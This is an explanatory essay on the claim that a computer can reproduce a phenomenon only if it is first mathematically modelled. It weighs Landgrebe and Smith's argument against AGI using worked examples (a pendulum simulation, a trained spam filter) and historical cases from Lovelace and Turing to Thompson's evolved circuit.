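# Must a phenomenon be mathematically modelled before a computer system can reproduce it?

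## What the claim says and what counts as a model

The modelling premise is the claim that engineering a computer system to reproduce a phenomenon requires a mathematical model of that phenomenon. Landgrebe and Smith state it most fully in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, where they write that to create a software emulation of a system's behaviour, we would need "a mathematical model of this system that enables prediction of the system's behaviour". They also claim that nobody can model the human mind in this way. If both claims are true, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine at least as intelligent as a human in every area, is impossible however fast computers become.

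Jobst Landgrebe is a scientist who founded the German AI company Cognotekt. Barry Smith is a philosopher known for his work on ontology, the systematic classification of what exists. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* first came out in 2022, and the second edition kept its core argument (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025). They defended the argument again in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026).

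The obvious objection is that spam filters, translation programs and chatbots all work, at least up to a point, even though nobody wrote down an equation for spam, translation or conversation. Whether this refutes the premise depends on what counts as a model, who has to have it, and when.

### Models, targets and two kinds of imitation

A mathematical model is a set of equations or rules relating quantities that stand for features of something in the world. An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps leading from an input to an output, and a program is an algorithm in a form that a computer can execute. The target is the phenomenon that the program should reproduce or predict, such as the swing of a pendulum, tomorrow's weather or a conversation.

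The Open University's teaching material on computer models calls them "always simplifications", because even a tiny piece of the world is too complex for any computer to represent exactly. A model therefore has to be judged by whether it is good enough for a given purpose, and some purposes demand more than others. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, rank three purposes from least to most useful: describing a phenomenon, explaining it and predicting it. In their 2022 book, they require models to be "synoptic and adequate". The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, explains that such a model makes predictions that are accurate enough for the task at hand.

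Simon also notices that the target can be ambiguous. Predicting where and when one particular hurricane will reach land is a different task from generating a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, copying one person's mind is different from building a new system with human-level intelligence, and AGI would require only the second.

The word "emulation", on which the premise depends, is similarly ambiguous. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport (2024) distinguishes it from simulation. One system simulates another's behaviour if it computes the same function, by any method. It emulates that behaviour if it also computes the function in the same way, for example with the same algorithm. Two programs might both put names into alphabetical order, one by repeatedly swapping neighbours and the other by sorting two halves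 of the list and merging them. Each program then simulates the other without emulating it. Rapaport treats the two notions as ends of a spectrum, since "the same way" can cover more or less detail.

Landgrebe and Smith define emulation as the imitation of one entity's behaviour by another. Rapaport places this near the detailed end of his spectrum, although the definition mentions only behaviour. If emulation includes copying the inner workings, the premise is close to a truism, since it is hard to see how anyone could deliberately copy a thing's workings without some description of them. But if matching the behaviour is enough, the premise is a substantial claim about engineering and could be false.

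### A model written by hand

The premise is at its most natural with a pendulum. Newton's laws give the angular acceleration of a frictionless pendulum as −(g/L) sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical, L its length and g the strength of gravity. A programmer who knows this can simulate the pendulum in a few lines of code. If a one-metre pendulum starts at rest at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and g is 9.81 metres per second squared, its initial acceleration is −1.95 radians per second squared. After a hundredth of a second, its velocity is about −0.0195 radians per second and its angle is about 0.1998 radians. The program repeats the calculation from the new angle and velocity, a hundred times for each simulated second.

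This is an explicit model, meaning that people wrote down equations or rules for the target before they built the system. Fourier's heat equation of 1822, an example from Landgrebe and Smith, is another. In these cases the premise is right about how the work is done, because the programmer needs the equation to write the loop.

### A model fitted to examples

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *Making AI Meaningful Again*, describe a different procedure, using the spam filter as their example. Developers collected millions of emails that recipients had marked as spam or valid, and fitted a function that takes an email and labels it as one or the other. Landgrebe and Smith call such models "agnostic" because they do not rely on prior knowledge about the task.

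The fitting, which engineers call training, is easiest to follow in a case too small to be useful. Suppose the only input is x, the number of times "winner" occurs in an email. The four examples are two genuine emails, with x = 0 and x = 1, which are labelled 0, and two spam emails, with x = 2 and x = 3, which are labelled 1.

The developer first chooses a function with an adjustable number, called a parameter, such as w in score = w × x, and decides that any score above 0.5 will count as spam. The parameter starts at 0, so every email scores 0 and the filter blocks nothing.

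The next step is to measure the error, commonly by squaring the difference between each email's score and its label, then averaging the squares. When w is 0, the two genuine emails add 0 and the two spam emails add 1 each, so the average error is 2/4, or 0.5.

An algorithm called the optimiser then adjusts the parameter w to reduce the error. Calculus gives the slope of the error, or how fast the error rises as w rises. For these four emails the slope is 7w − 2.5. At w = 0 it is −2.5, so increasing w slightly reduces the error. The optimiser multiplies the slope by a small step size, here 0.1, and moves w by that amount in the direction that reduces the error. This takes w from 0 to 0.25, and the cycle starts again.

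| Adjustments made | w | Average error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | −2.50 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.094 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.057 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 0.348 | 0.054 | −0.07 |
| many | 0.357 | 0.054 | 0 |

With w at 0.357 the four emails score 0, 0.36, 0.71 and 1.07, and all of them fall on the correct side of 0.5.

The filter can now be tested on emails that were not used in the fitting. A new spam email with four occurrences of "winner" scores 1.43, and the filter catches it. A colleague's message about a school raffle, with two occurrences, scores 0.71, and the filter wrongly blocks it. The average error on these two emails is 0.35, more than six times the error on the original four. Two emails are far too few to measure anything, but comparing the error on new emails with the error on the original ones is what matters. Landgrebe and Smith write the training error as (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ),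 yᵢ), which is the average, over n examples, of an error measure ℓ applied to the output f(xᵢ) and the correct answer yᵢ. The true error is the expected value of ℓ over the whole distribution, meaning all the emails that might arrive, weighted by how likely each one is. Training directly lowers only the training error, in the hope that the true error will fall too. Mathematicians can prove that it does under certain assumptions.

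One of those assumptions is that future emails will resemble the examples. Landgrebe and Smith say spam filters need retraining so often because emails stop resembling the examples, which engineers call distribution shift. They also require the examples to be plentiful and reasonably consistent, with similar inputs leading to similar outputs. They think recipients' judgements of spam meet these requirements, because people have a motive to become good at spotting it, but that oil prices do not, because political and economic events have no steady relation to them.

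Real systems differ from the four-email filter mainly in scale and in the form of the function. The filter has one parameter, while the original Transformer, a 2017 translation program that Landgrebe and Smith discuss, has 213 million, and later language models have many more. Training still follows broadly the same cycle of measuring the error and adjusting the parameters.

### What people supply and what they do not

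The developer of the little filter supplied the labelled examples, the form of the function, the error measure, and the optimiser with its step size. The fitting, not the developer, produced the number 0.357 and the rule that the trained filter effectively follows, which is to block any email that contains "winner" at least twice.

The example makes the contrast look sharper than it is, because whoever decided to count the word "winner" already knew something about spam. A fuller filter takes the sender, the subject and the whole text as input, and training determines which words matter, but some human knowledge still gets in. Landgrebe and Smith point out that engineers who train only on examples that experts have checked are using prior knowledge, if only a little. Many cases fall between the pendulum program and a fully agnostic filter, but choosing the inputs or the training examples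 does not amount to writing an equation for how people judge their email.

The result is a learned model, an input-output function whose parameters an optimiser has set from data. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such models exist and that they are mathematics. In a footnote to *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they contrast the usual explicit mathematics, which a mathematician constructs by thinking, with "implicit" mathematics, in which equations come from "feeding externally derived data into a machine" and may have billions or trillions of parameters. They had already gone further in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), where they conceded that optimisation algorithms can create models that humans would not be able to construct explicitly, and that people often cannot understand how the resulting equations solve the problem. Pointing out that nobody wrote a neural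 network's equations by hand is therefore not enough to answer them.

### Three readings of the premise

With this distinction in hand, the premise can mean at least three things.

On the first reading, people must have an explicit model of the target before they can build the system. Most readers will take the premise this way, and some of Landgrebe and Smith's wording suggests it. In their 2019 paper, they argue that because there are no mathematical models of human dialogue, there are no programs that implement such models. But it would be unfair to hold them to this reading, because in the same paper they give the lack of explicitly designed models as only one of two reasons for their conclusion. The other is that machine-learned models, though successful in translation, cannot be extended to dialogue in general.

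On the second reading, the finished program must be or contain a mathematical model of the target, however that model was produced. Landgrebe and Smith come close to this in the book, where they call every computational AI "just a set of Turing-computable mathematical models", meaning models a computer can work through step by step. They put it more briefly in 2026: "algorithms implement mathematical models".

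The spam filter shows how these two readings differ. Its trained function is an equation that approximates the recipients' verdicts, so the finished program contains a mathematical model. But the developers neither had nor needed an equation for those verdicts when they started. The claim that software requires an explicit model in advance is therefore false as a general rule, though the example does not refute the claim that the finished program must contain some model.

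However, every program that turns inputs into outputs computes some function. If matching the target's outputs is enough to make that function a model of the target, then every successful simulation contains a model by definition, and the premise cannot be used to work out in advance what is impossible. A more demanding version would require an internal model, meaning a structure inside the system that represents how its environment works and that the system uses. Whether trained networks contain such structures has to be tested by experiment. In 2023 Landgrebe and Smith described the outcome of training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, as an "approximative mathematical model of the sample corpus", which makes it a model of the texts and not of the people who wrote them.

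If a learned model is enough, the fact that nobody can write down equations for the mind does not rule out AGI. Landgrebe and Smith's argument against AGI therefore also needs the claim that no optimiser will ever find an adequate model. They say that humans cannot create mathematics that captures complex systems as wholes, either by explicit modelling or with optimisation algorithms that yield "huge implicit models". By complex systems they mean systems such as brains and the weather, which they argue mathematics cannot predict because they are open and constantly changing. That claim needs its own evidence, because it does not follow from the premise that a phenomenon must be modelled before a computer can reproduce it.

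On the third reading, the builders must have a model that predicts whether the finished system will meet its requirements. Engineers apply the same standard when they calculate a bridge's load before building it. This reading fits Landgrebe and Smith's explanation that they mean models "that would allow us to engineer AI systems that can fulfill the requirements". However, the premise as originally worded concerns predictions about the target, whereas this reading concerns predictions about the machine, and it is possible to have one without the other. Developers who set aside some labelled emails for testing can estimate how often their spam filter will err on similar ones, without any theory of how people recognise spam. The estimate holds until spammers change their wording. That is usually good enough for an email filter, where mistakes usually do little harm, but it may not be for a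 driverless car.

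## Arguments from the nature of programming and engineering

For most of the history of computing, a person had to write every step of a program, so it is natural to think that this person must first understand whatever the program is to reproduce. This is the most intuitive argument for the first reading of the modelling premise, that people need an explicit model of the target before they can build the system. The idea predates electronic computers.

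### What a programmer has to know

In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that he never built. Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerating its powers in *Notes by the Translator* (1843), writing that it could not originate anything, but could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She described its powers as "co-extensive with our knowledge of the laws of analysis itself", analysis being the higher mathematics of her day. She thought it might even compose elaborate music if the relations between pitched sounds could be expressed in a form it could operate on.

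Landgrebe and Smith claim her as a forerunner. In their 2019 paper, they read her as asserting that a machine will never have a counterpart of human intentions, or learn as humans do, until we know how to tell it to. They add that telling it to would require us to create mathematical models of these human characteristics.

Lovelace required knowledge of a procedure, which is less than knowledge of a subject. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only add, so a person had to calculate the first entries of a table before the machine could extend it. The Analytical Engine needed only the order of the operations. In one of her examples, the engine is to eliminate nine unknowns from ten equations. This takes 330 rounds of two multiplications and a subtraction, and three cards, used repeatedly, can direct all of them. Nobody needs to have solved the equations beforehand, as Lovelace explained: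 "Provided we know the series of operations to be gone through, that is sufficient."

The developer of the four-email spam filter knew a series of operations in this sense: score the emails, measure the error, find the slope, and move the parameter. He did not know that the parameter would settle at 0.357, and he had no theory of why people dislike emails about winners. Lovelace's sentence is therefore also true of trained systems, because we know how to order the training.

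A century later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave artificial intelligence its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They based the project on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be ...". They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, more than a lack of speed or memory.

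The conjecture is that a precise description is sufficient for a simulation, but the proposal does not contain the modelling premise that such a description is necessary. Two of the proposal's topics fit poorly with that premise: networks of artificial neurons that form concepts, and machines that improve themselves. The conjecture also covers "every aspect of learning", and someone could describe exactly how a machine learns without being able to describe what it will have learned. However, description was necessary for symbolic AI, the approach behind the best-known AI programs of the next three decades, because those programs consisted largely of rules and facts that people had written down.

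### Waiting for a theory

Some people think AGI is possible but must wait for a theory. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, takes this view in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He argues that AGI must be possible because computation is universal. Given enough time and memory, some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate anything the laws of physics require an object to do, in any desired detail. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does, but nobody knows which one.

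Deutsch thinks the missing knowledge is philosophical. In his view, the ability to create new explanations sets people apart, and they use it the way the philosopher Karl Popper said scientists do, by guessing and then criticising the guesses. He argues that nobody can say what an AGI program should do until somebody understands how that works. He compares hoping to turn experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas with treating infectious diseases by balancing the bodily humours. In the full essay, *Creative blocks*, he writes that the ability to create explanations "cannot be specified" as everything else about a program can.

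The argument from universality does not seem to support the demand for a theory. By Deutsch's principle, somebody with the laws of physics, an exact record of one brain and an enormous computer could emulate that brain with a model of its parts and no theory of thought, though nobody can do this in practice. If creativity really resists specification, programmers cannot write the specification before the program, as they usually do, but that might equally be a reason to look for methods that need no specification. Deutsch rules out learning from data because he agrees with Popper that nobody derives theories from data. His case for a theory first depends on that view, which is much more disputable than universality.

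David Deutsch has not abandoned his 2012 claim that the philosophy has to come first, but he has agreed to a test that could count against it. In September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him to imagine that a future language model, GPT-8, had solved quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it chose the problem. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* (Windows Central, 2025) reports that Deutsch accepted this as a test. He did not change his account of intelligence. *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* (The Decoder) quotes him as saying that thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and that science is not a matter of extracting theories from data. If present training methods produced a model that passed the test, it would be a counterexample to his 2012 claim.

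In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist and entrepreneur Erik Larson names a different missing theory, a theory of abduction. Abduction, a term from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, means guessing an explanation for a surprising fact. If the street is wet, it may have rained, a hydrant may have burst, or somebody may have washed a car, and almost any knowledge about the world could help to decide between these explanations. Deduction draws out what follows from given rules, and induction generalises from examples. Larson argues that symbolic programs perform deduction, that machine learning performs induction, and that nobody knows how to program abduction or build it out of the other two. He concludes that nobody knows how to achieve AGI and that confident forecasts of its arrival are a myth, but he does not conclude that AGI is impossible.

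Larson may well be right that nobody can write down a procedure for abduction, but that does not rule out a trained system performing it, because a system need not work the way it was trained. In the spam example, the optimiser calculated slopes to produce a filter that only counts a word. Calling the training inductive therefore does not establish what the trained function does, which only tests of trained systems can determine.

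### Skill without rules

Programmers who want rules for a skill usually begin by asking someone who has it, but that person often cannot fully explain it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called what we cannot tell "tacit knowledge". For example, people can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how.

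Michael Polanyi's best example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve keeps the bicycle upright. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. The radius of the curve is v²/(g tan θ), where v is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration and θ is the angle of lean. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres, and at half that speed it is about 7 metres. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and telling it to a learner does not keep the learner upright.

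The bicycle example shows that a skilled person may be unable to supply a model, but not that no model exists, since Polanyi has just given part of one. A robot's designer could use the formula that the cyclist does not know.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption that people can formalise everything they know how to do. He argued that applying a rule takes judgement about whether it covers the situation. If a second rule supplies that judgement, applying it takes judgement too, and so on without end. People escape this regress, he argued, because their bodies, needs and upbringing make situations already meaningful to them. He saw no way to write all of this down as facts and rules.

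Dreyfus agreed with the symbolic researchers that programming intelligence their way requires a formal account of it. They expected to succeed by finding one, but he expected them to fail because he thought none existed. Landgrebe and Smith's argument has the same structure, but they base it on the complexity of the brain.

But Dreyfus did not think that every machine needs such an account. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, took seriously the possibility that neural networks could behave intelligently in a domain without anyone having a theory of that domain. They remained doubtful because a network can generalise from its examples to new cases in countless ways. To pick the ways that people find sensible, they thought, it might need to share a good deal of human life. This is a serious worry about learned models, but it does not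 support the first reading.

### When the mechanism is simpler than the description

The mathematical version of the link between describing and building comes from *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. At each moment, their artificial neuron fires if the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is active. Otherwise it stays silent.

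One such neuron is enough for the rule "go if the light is green and not red". The green light excites it, the red light inhibits it, and the threshold is 1. It fires only when green is on and red is off, so it does not fire if a fault turns on both. A designer can join such neurons into a network for any rule that combines finitely many conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, drew a consequence from this work in a 1948 lecture, published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He argued that if people can describe a behaviour completely and unambiguously, some finite network of these neurons can carry it out. He thought the converse obvious, since anyone who has the network can describe it completely. This appears to prove that a phenomenon must be mathematically modelled before a computer can reproduce it.

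Von Neumann then pointed out that a full description might be impractically long. It is easy to describe how to recognise a triangle with straight sides. But people also recognise triangles that are crooked, half hidden or merely suggested by shading, and they can do the same with countless other shapes. Nobody knew whether a full description of this ability would take thousands of volumes or millions. He thought the simplest description might be the wiring diagram of the visual part of the brain, in which case the mechanism would be simpler than any other description of what it does.

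Von Neumann offered this as a conjecture. If it is right, a description of the behaviour still exists, as the second reading requires, because the network itself serves as one. But builders could not follow the usual order of writing the description first and deriving the network from it. They would have to get the network some other way, for example by copying a brain or by starting with something simpler that develops into it.

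### Turing's learning machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) asked how to program a computer to pass for a human in typed conversation. He guessed that this would take no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people could fill that in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. He wrote that a faster method seemed desirable, and proposed starting with a simpler program.

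Turing proposed programming a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. This process resembles evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. Turing expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a way to fix it.

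The simplest teaching would use rewards and punishments. The machine would become more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward and less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment. Turing saw that these signals alone could not be enough, because the amount of information they convey cannot exceed the number of signals. He also wanted other channels, such as a symbolic language for giving orders.

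Turing argued that a machine can change its own rules without paradox, because the basic rules stay fixed and learning changes only rules "of a rather less pretentious kind". He compared the fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States. In the spam filter, likewise, the fitting procedure stays the same while the parameter changes.

Turing concluded that the teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He therefore found it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. He also quoted the physicist Douglas Hartree, who pointed out in 1949 that Lovelace's remark does not rule out a machine that learns.

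In 1950 this was still mostly a plan. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He had taught one child machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a success. He also did not insist that the child start almost blank. He considered building in a complete system of logical inference, which would have meant a great deal of explicit design.

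Biology offers some support for the idea that a short description can produce a very complicated mind. Michael Nielsen made a rough calculation in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million positions, each worth two bits of information. If half of the difference concerns the brain, that is 125 million bits, about thirty times the text of the King James Bible. A coarse description of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 70 quadrillion bits, more than 500 million times as many.

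Even the whole human genome, including the DNA humans share with chimpanzees, is too small to list the brain's connections. Its roughly three billion positions hold about six billion bits, which is more than ten million times too few. Genes can at most set up a brain that forms its connections as it grows and learns.

Nielsen also describes an experiment from 2000, in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed a rough version of the map of directions usually found in the visual area, and the ferrets learned to respond to lights in simple tests. Nielsen warns that these tests covered only very crude aspects of vision, and he contrasts the results with evidence that many human abilities depend on specialised brain regions.

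The comparison undermines the idea that people would have to describe the adult mind. The learner would still be hard to design. Evolution took a very long time to produce the human one, and Deutsch would say that we do not understand how it works.

### Landgrebe and Smith's appeal to Turing

Given all this, it is surprising that Landgrebe and Smith cite Turing in support of the modelling premise. In 2019 they wrote that he had often pointed out that we can model only what we can describe mathematically. In 2023 they attributed to his 1937 paper the claim that "only what can be modelled mathematically can be emulated in a machine".

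Turing's *On Computable Numbers* defines an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of instructions. Turing showed that one universal machine can do the work of any other such machine if it receives the other's table in coded form. He also proved that no machine can decide, for every formula of a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable. The paper has no theory of how people might model brains, weather or conversation.

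Turing's universal machine gives Landgrebe and Smith's claim some support. It copies another machine by following that machine's instructions, so it must have them. Rapaport calls this emulation in the strict sense, because the copy reproduces the method as well as the result. But the instructions need not come from a theory of the phenomenon being reproduced, and they can include a trained network's parameters as easily as Newton's laws. Landgrebe and Smith also cite Turing for the view that a computer turns numbers into numbers "using a mathematical model". Rapaport objects that Turing's machines operate on strings of symbols, which need not stand for numbers.

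Turing's 1950 paper fits their claim even less well. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation. For example, a driver who sees red and green traffic lights together may decide to stop, but that decision may cause a further difficulty later. Turing denied that this shows people are not machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature that apply to a person's body. The lack of a complete set of rules does not show that there are no such laws.

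Turing argued that a failed search for laws of behaviour would prove little. As an example, he described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict a new one. The program followed exact rules, but an observer had no hope of finding them from outside. The example raises a difficulty for both sides, because people may fail to model something that does have a model, and even a large supply of examples doesn't guarantee that a person or an optimiser can recover the rule.

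Turing also distinguished imitation from prediction, which Landgrebe and Smith's premise conflates. His example was a differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine whose answers are slightly inexact. A digital computer could not predict exactly what answer the analyser would give for π, but it could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. If the analyser's answers followed the same probabilities, the two machines would agree only about 37 per cent of the time, yet an interrogator would find it very hard to tell them apart. The list of probabilities is itself a small mathematical model, so the example does not refute the second reading, but it does count against the demand that a model predict the target's behaviour case by case.

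### Steam engines and aircraft

Outside computing, engineers have often built things before they had a theory of them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine near Dudley in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of heat engines in 1824, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics only around 1850.

Newcomen's generation could, however, draw on experiments with air pressure and vacuums going back to the 1640s. In his engine, steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure drove the piston into the partial vacuum. The Dudley cylinder was 21 inches across, so its piston had an area of about 346 square inches. At an atmospheric pressure of 14.7 pounds per square inch, the greatest possible push was about 5,100 pounds. Anyone who knew the piston's area and the atmospheric pressure could estimate what the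 engine might lift, without knowing what heat is.

Later improvements also relied on partial knowledge. Around 1770 John Smeaton roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen engines by changing one feature at a time and measuring the effect. James Watt measured how much steam a model engine used, found that reheating the cylinder at every stroke wasted most of it, and added a separate condenser so that the cylinder could stay hot. Thermodynamics later showed that no engine can turn more than 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures, measured from absolute zero, at which it takes in and gives off heat. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 27 °C, that limit is about 20 per cent. Mine owners bought Newcomen's engines even though their efficiency was less than 1 per cent.

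The Wright brothers are a similar case. They flew in December 1903, when the modern theory of lift was only beginning and few engineers had heard of it. But they had an equation for the lift of a wing, k × S × V² × C, where S is the wing's area, V the airspeed, C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant for the pressure of moving air. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, so they built a small wind tunnel and tested about two hundred model wings.

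The Wrights also stopped trusting the accepted value of k, 0.005, which went back to Smeaton, and arrived at about 0.0033. For a wing of 510 square feet at 30 miles per hour, with C at 0.5, the old value gives about 1,150 pounds of lift and the new one about 760. The 1903 machine weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot.

The Wrights' equation was somewhere between an explicit model and a learned one. Earlier engineers had worked out its form, and the numbers that could not be derived from theory came from measurements. The equation was enough to design an aircraft, though it did not explain why a wing lifts.

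A defender of the modelling premise can fairly reply that steam and air obey the laws of physics whether or not the engineer knows them, whereas a program for conversation contains only what somebody put there. That is true of programs that people write line by line. But a trained system gets much of what the programmer does not know from its training examples, much as the Wrights got what they did not know from the air in the wind tunnel. The analogy fails if the examples do not contain what the task requires. Landgrebe and Smith think this is the case for conversation, and the history of steam engines does not show whether they are right.

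### The dispute about alchemy

Machine-learning researchers also argued about this in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting a prize for work with Benjamin Recht at the NIPS conference, the field's main annual meeting. Alchemists had made useful discoveries in metalworking, glass and dyes, he said, but they had also believed that they could turn base metals into gold. He described a team whose errors in training rose from under 25 per cent to nearly 100 because someone had changed how the software rounded numbers. He said such methods might do for sharing photographs, but he did not want them in systems that govern health care or public debate.

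Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that engineering has almost always come before the theory that explains it. He said the telescope came before optical theory, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics and the computer before computer science. He also warned that researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than a decade because the theory was weak, despite good evidence that they worked.

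LeCun's history is oversimplified, because theory sometimes came first. Turing described the universal machine about ten years before engineers built electronic computers that stored their own programs, and James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves more than twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced any. But the steam engine came before the theory that explained it, and one clear exception is enough to refute the claim that theory must always come first.

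Rahimi had not made that claim. He knew that people were building successful neural networks without a theory of them, but he wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let engineers understand why a method works and notice when it is about to stop working. His position is close to the third reading, on which builders need a model that predicts whether the finished system will meet its requirements. LeCun's examples are much weaker evidence against this reading, since early steam boilers sometimes exploded.

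### A circuit that nobody designed

The purest case of building something without a model of its mechanism is probably an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson produced at the University of Sussex and reported in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He wanted the circuit to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at one voltage for the first and at another for the second.

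Thompson used a chip whose cells a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. He used 100 cells with 18 bits each, so the whole circuit was set by a string of 1,800 bits, of which there are about 10⁵⁴². He gave the chip no clock, which made the task harder because each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while a single pulse of the faster tone lasts 50 millionths of a second, over ten thousand times as long.

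He began with 50 random strings and loaded each onto the real chip. He played the chip five half-second bursts of each tone, in shuffled order, and scored the string higher the more the chip's average output differed between the two tones. Higher-scoring strings had more offspring, which combined pieces of their parents with a few random changes. After about 4,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the circuit told the tones apart almost perfectly. The search had tried roughly 200,000 of the 10⁵⁴² possible strings.

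Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked by fixing cells at a constant value one after another. Most cells turned out not to matter, but a few did even though no wired path led from them to the output. They presumably affected their neighbours through some physical side effect that chip designers normally try to suppress. In a 1999 paper, *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, Thompson and Paul Layzell traced much of the circuit's behaviour but could not fully explain how it responded to pulses. The circuit seemed completely inactive during a pulse, yet within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended, its response already depended on how long the pulse had been.

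Nobody had a model of this mechanism before the circuit existed, or a complete one afterwards. But Thompson did have an exact statement of what the circuit should do and a score he could calculate for any candidate. The target was also very simple, since any electronics student could write down the difference between the two tones. And because the circuit relied on the physics of one particular chip, it was not strictly a program. The circuit shows that builders need not know how their system will work, but not that they can do without a way of telling success from failure. Such a score is much harder to supply for an open-ended conversation.

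The missing explanation had practical consequences. The circuit worked only within a range of about ten degrees Celsius, roughly the temperatures at which it had evolved. When Thompson loaded the same string onto another part of the same chip, the circuit performed worse and needed about a hundred more generations to recover. He and Layzell later evolved sturdier circuits by scoring every candidate on several chips at once, at different temperatures. They could do this without understanding the mechanism, but they had to know the conditions in which the circuit would be used.

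## The argument from complex systems and its critics

Thompson could evolve his circuit because the task never changed and he could score every attempt. Landgrebe and Smith argue that engineers have no such fixed task for intelligence, because it comes from a complex system, the human nervous system, which exists among other complex systems. In their view, the brain obeys the laws of physics, but people cannot derive from those laws the mathematics they would need to engineer its equal. They think this rules out even a machine with the general intelligence of a crow.

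### The argument from A1 to C

Landgrebe and Smith set out their argument in seven steps in the foreword to their 2022 book:

- A1. An AGI requires technology at least roughly as intelligent as people are.
- A2. Engineers can create such technology only by emulating the human neurocognitive system in software.
- B1. Emulating a system's behaviour in software requires a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
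- B2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4. Nobody can therefore emulate it in software.
- C. AGI is therefore impossible.

B1 is the modelling premise. B4 follows from B1, B2 and B3, and C follows from A1, A2 and B4, so a critic has to reject a premise or show that a word changes its meaning within the argument. Critics have tried both. In 2024 the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* published a symposium on the book. Janna Hastings introduced the symposium in *In Our Own Image*, and Landgrebe and Smith replied to the contributors in the same issue.

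A2 is a strong claim because it says that the only known example of human-level intelligence is also the only route to it. Landgrebe and Smith's own definition makes this hard to defend. They count a system as an AGI if it is at least as intelligent as people or copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. Whether a system copes depends on its results, and different mechanisms can produce the same results. Rapaport objects that most AI researchers want something that does what a brain does, and that nobody has shown that this requires the brain's structure.

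Landgrebe and Smith accept that DeepMind's Go program outplays people without emulating a Go player, but they say its method works only in confined settings with fixed rules. In 2026 they added that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to be working, since even a partial disturbance such as intoxication impairs it. Such impairment shows how much people depend on their own brains, but it does not show that a different kind of machine would need the same parts, just as aeroplanes do not need the wing muscles that birds need to fly.

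### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with logic systems, whose behaviour people can predict with equations and logic. Pendulum clocks and computers are logic systems, and the solar system comes close to being one. A nuclear reactor is also one, they say, until it goes out of control.

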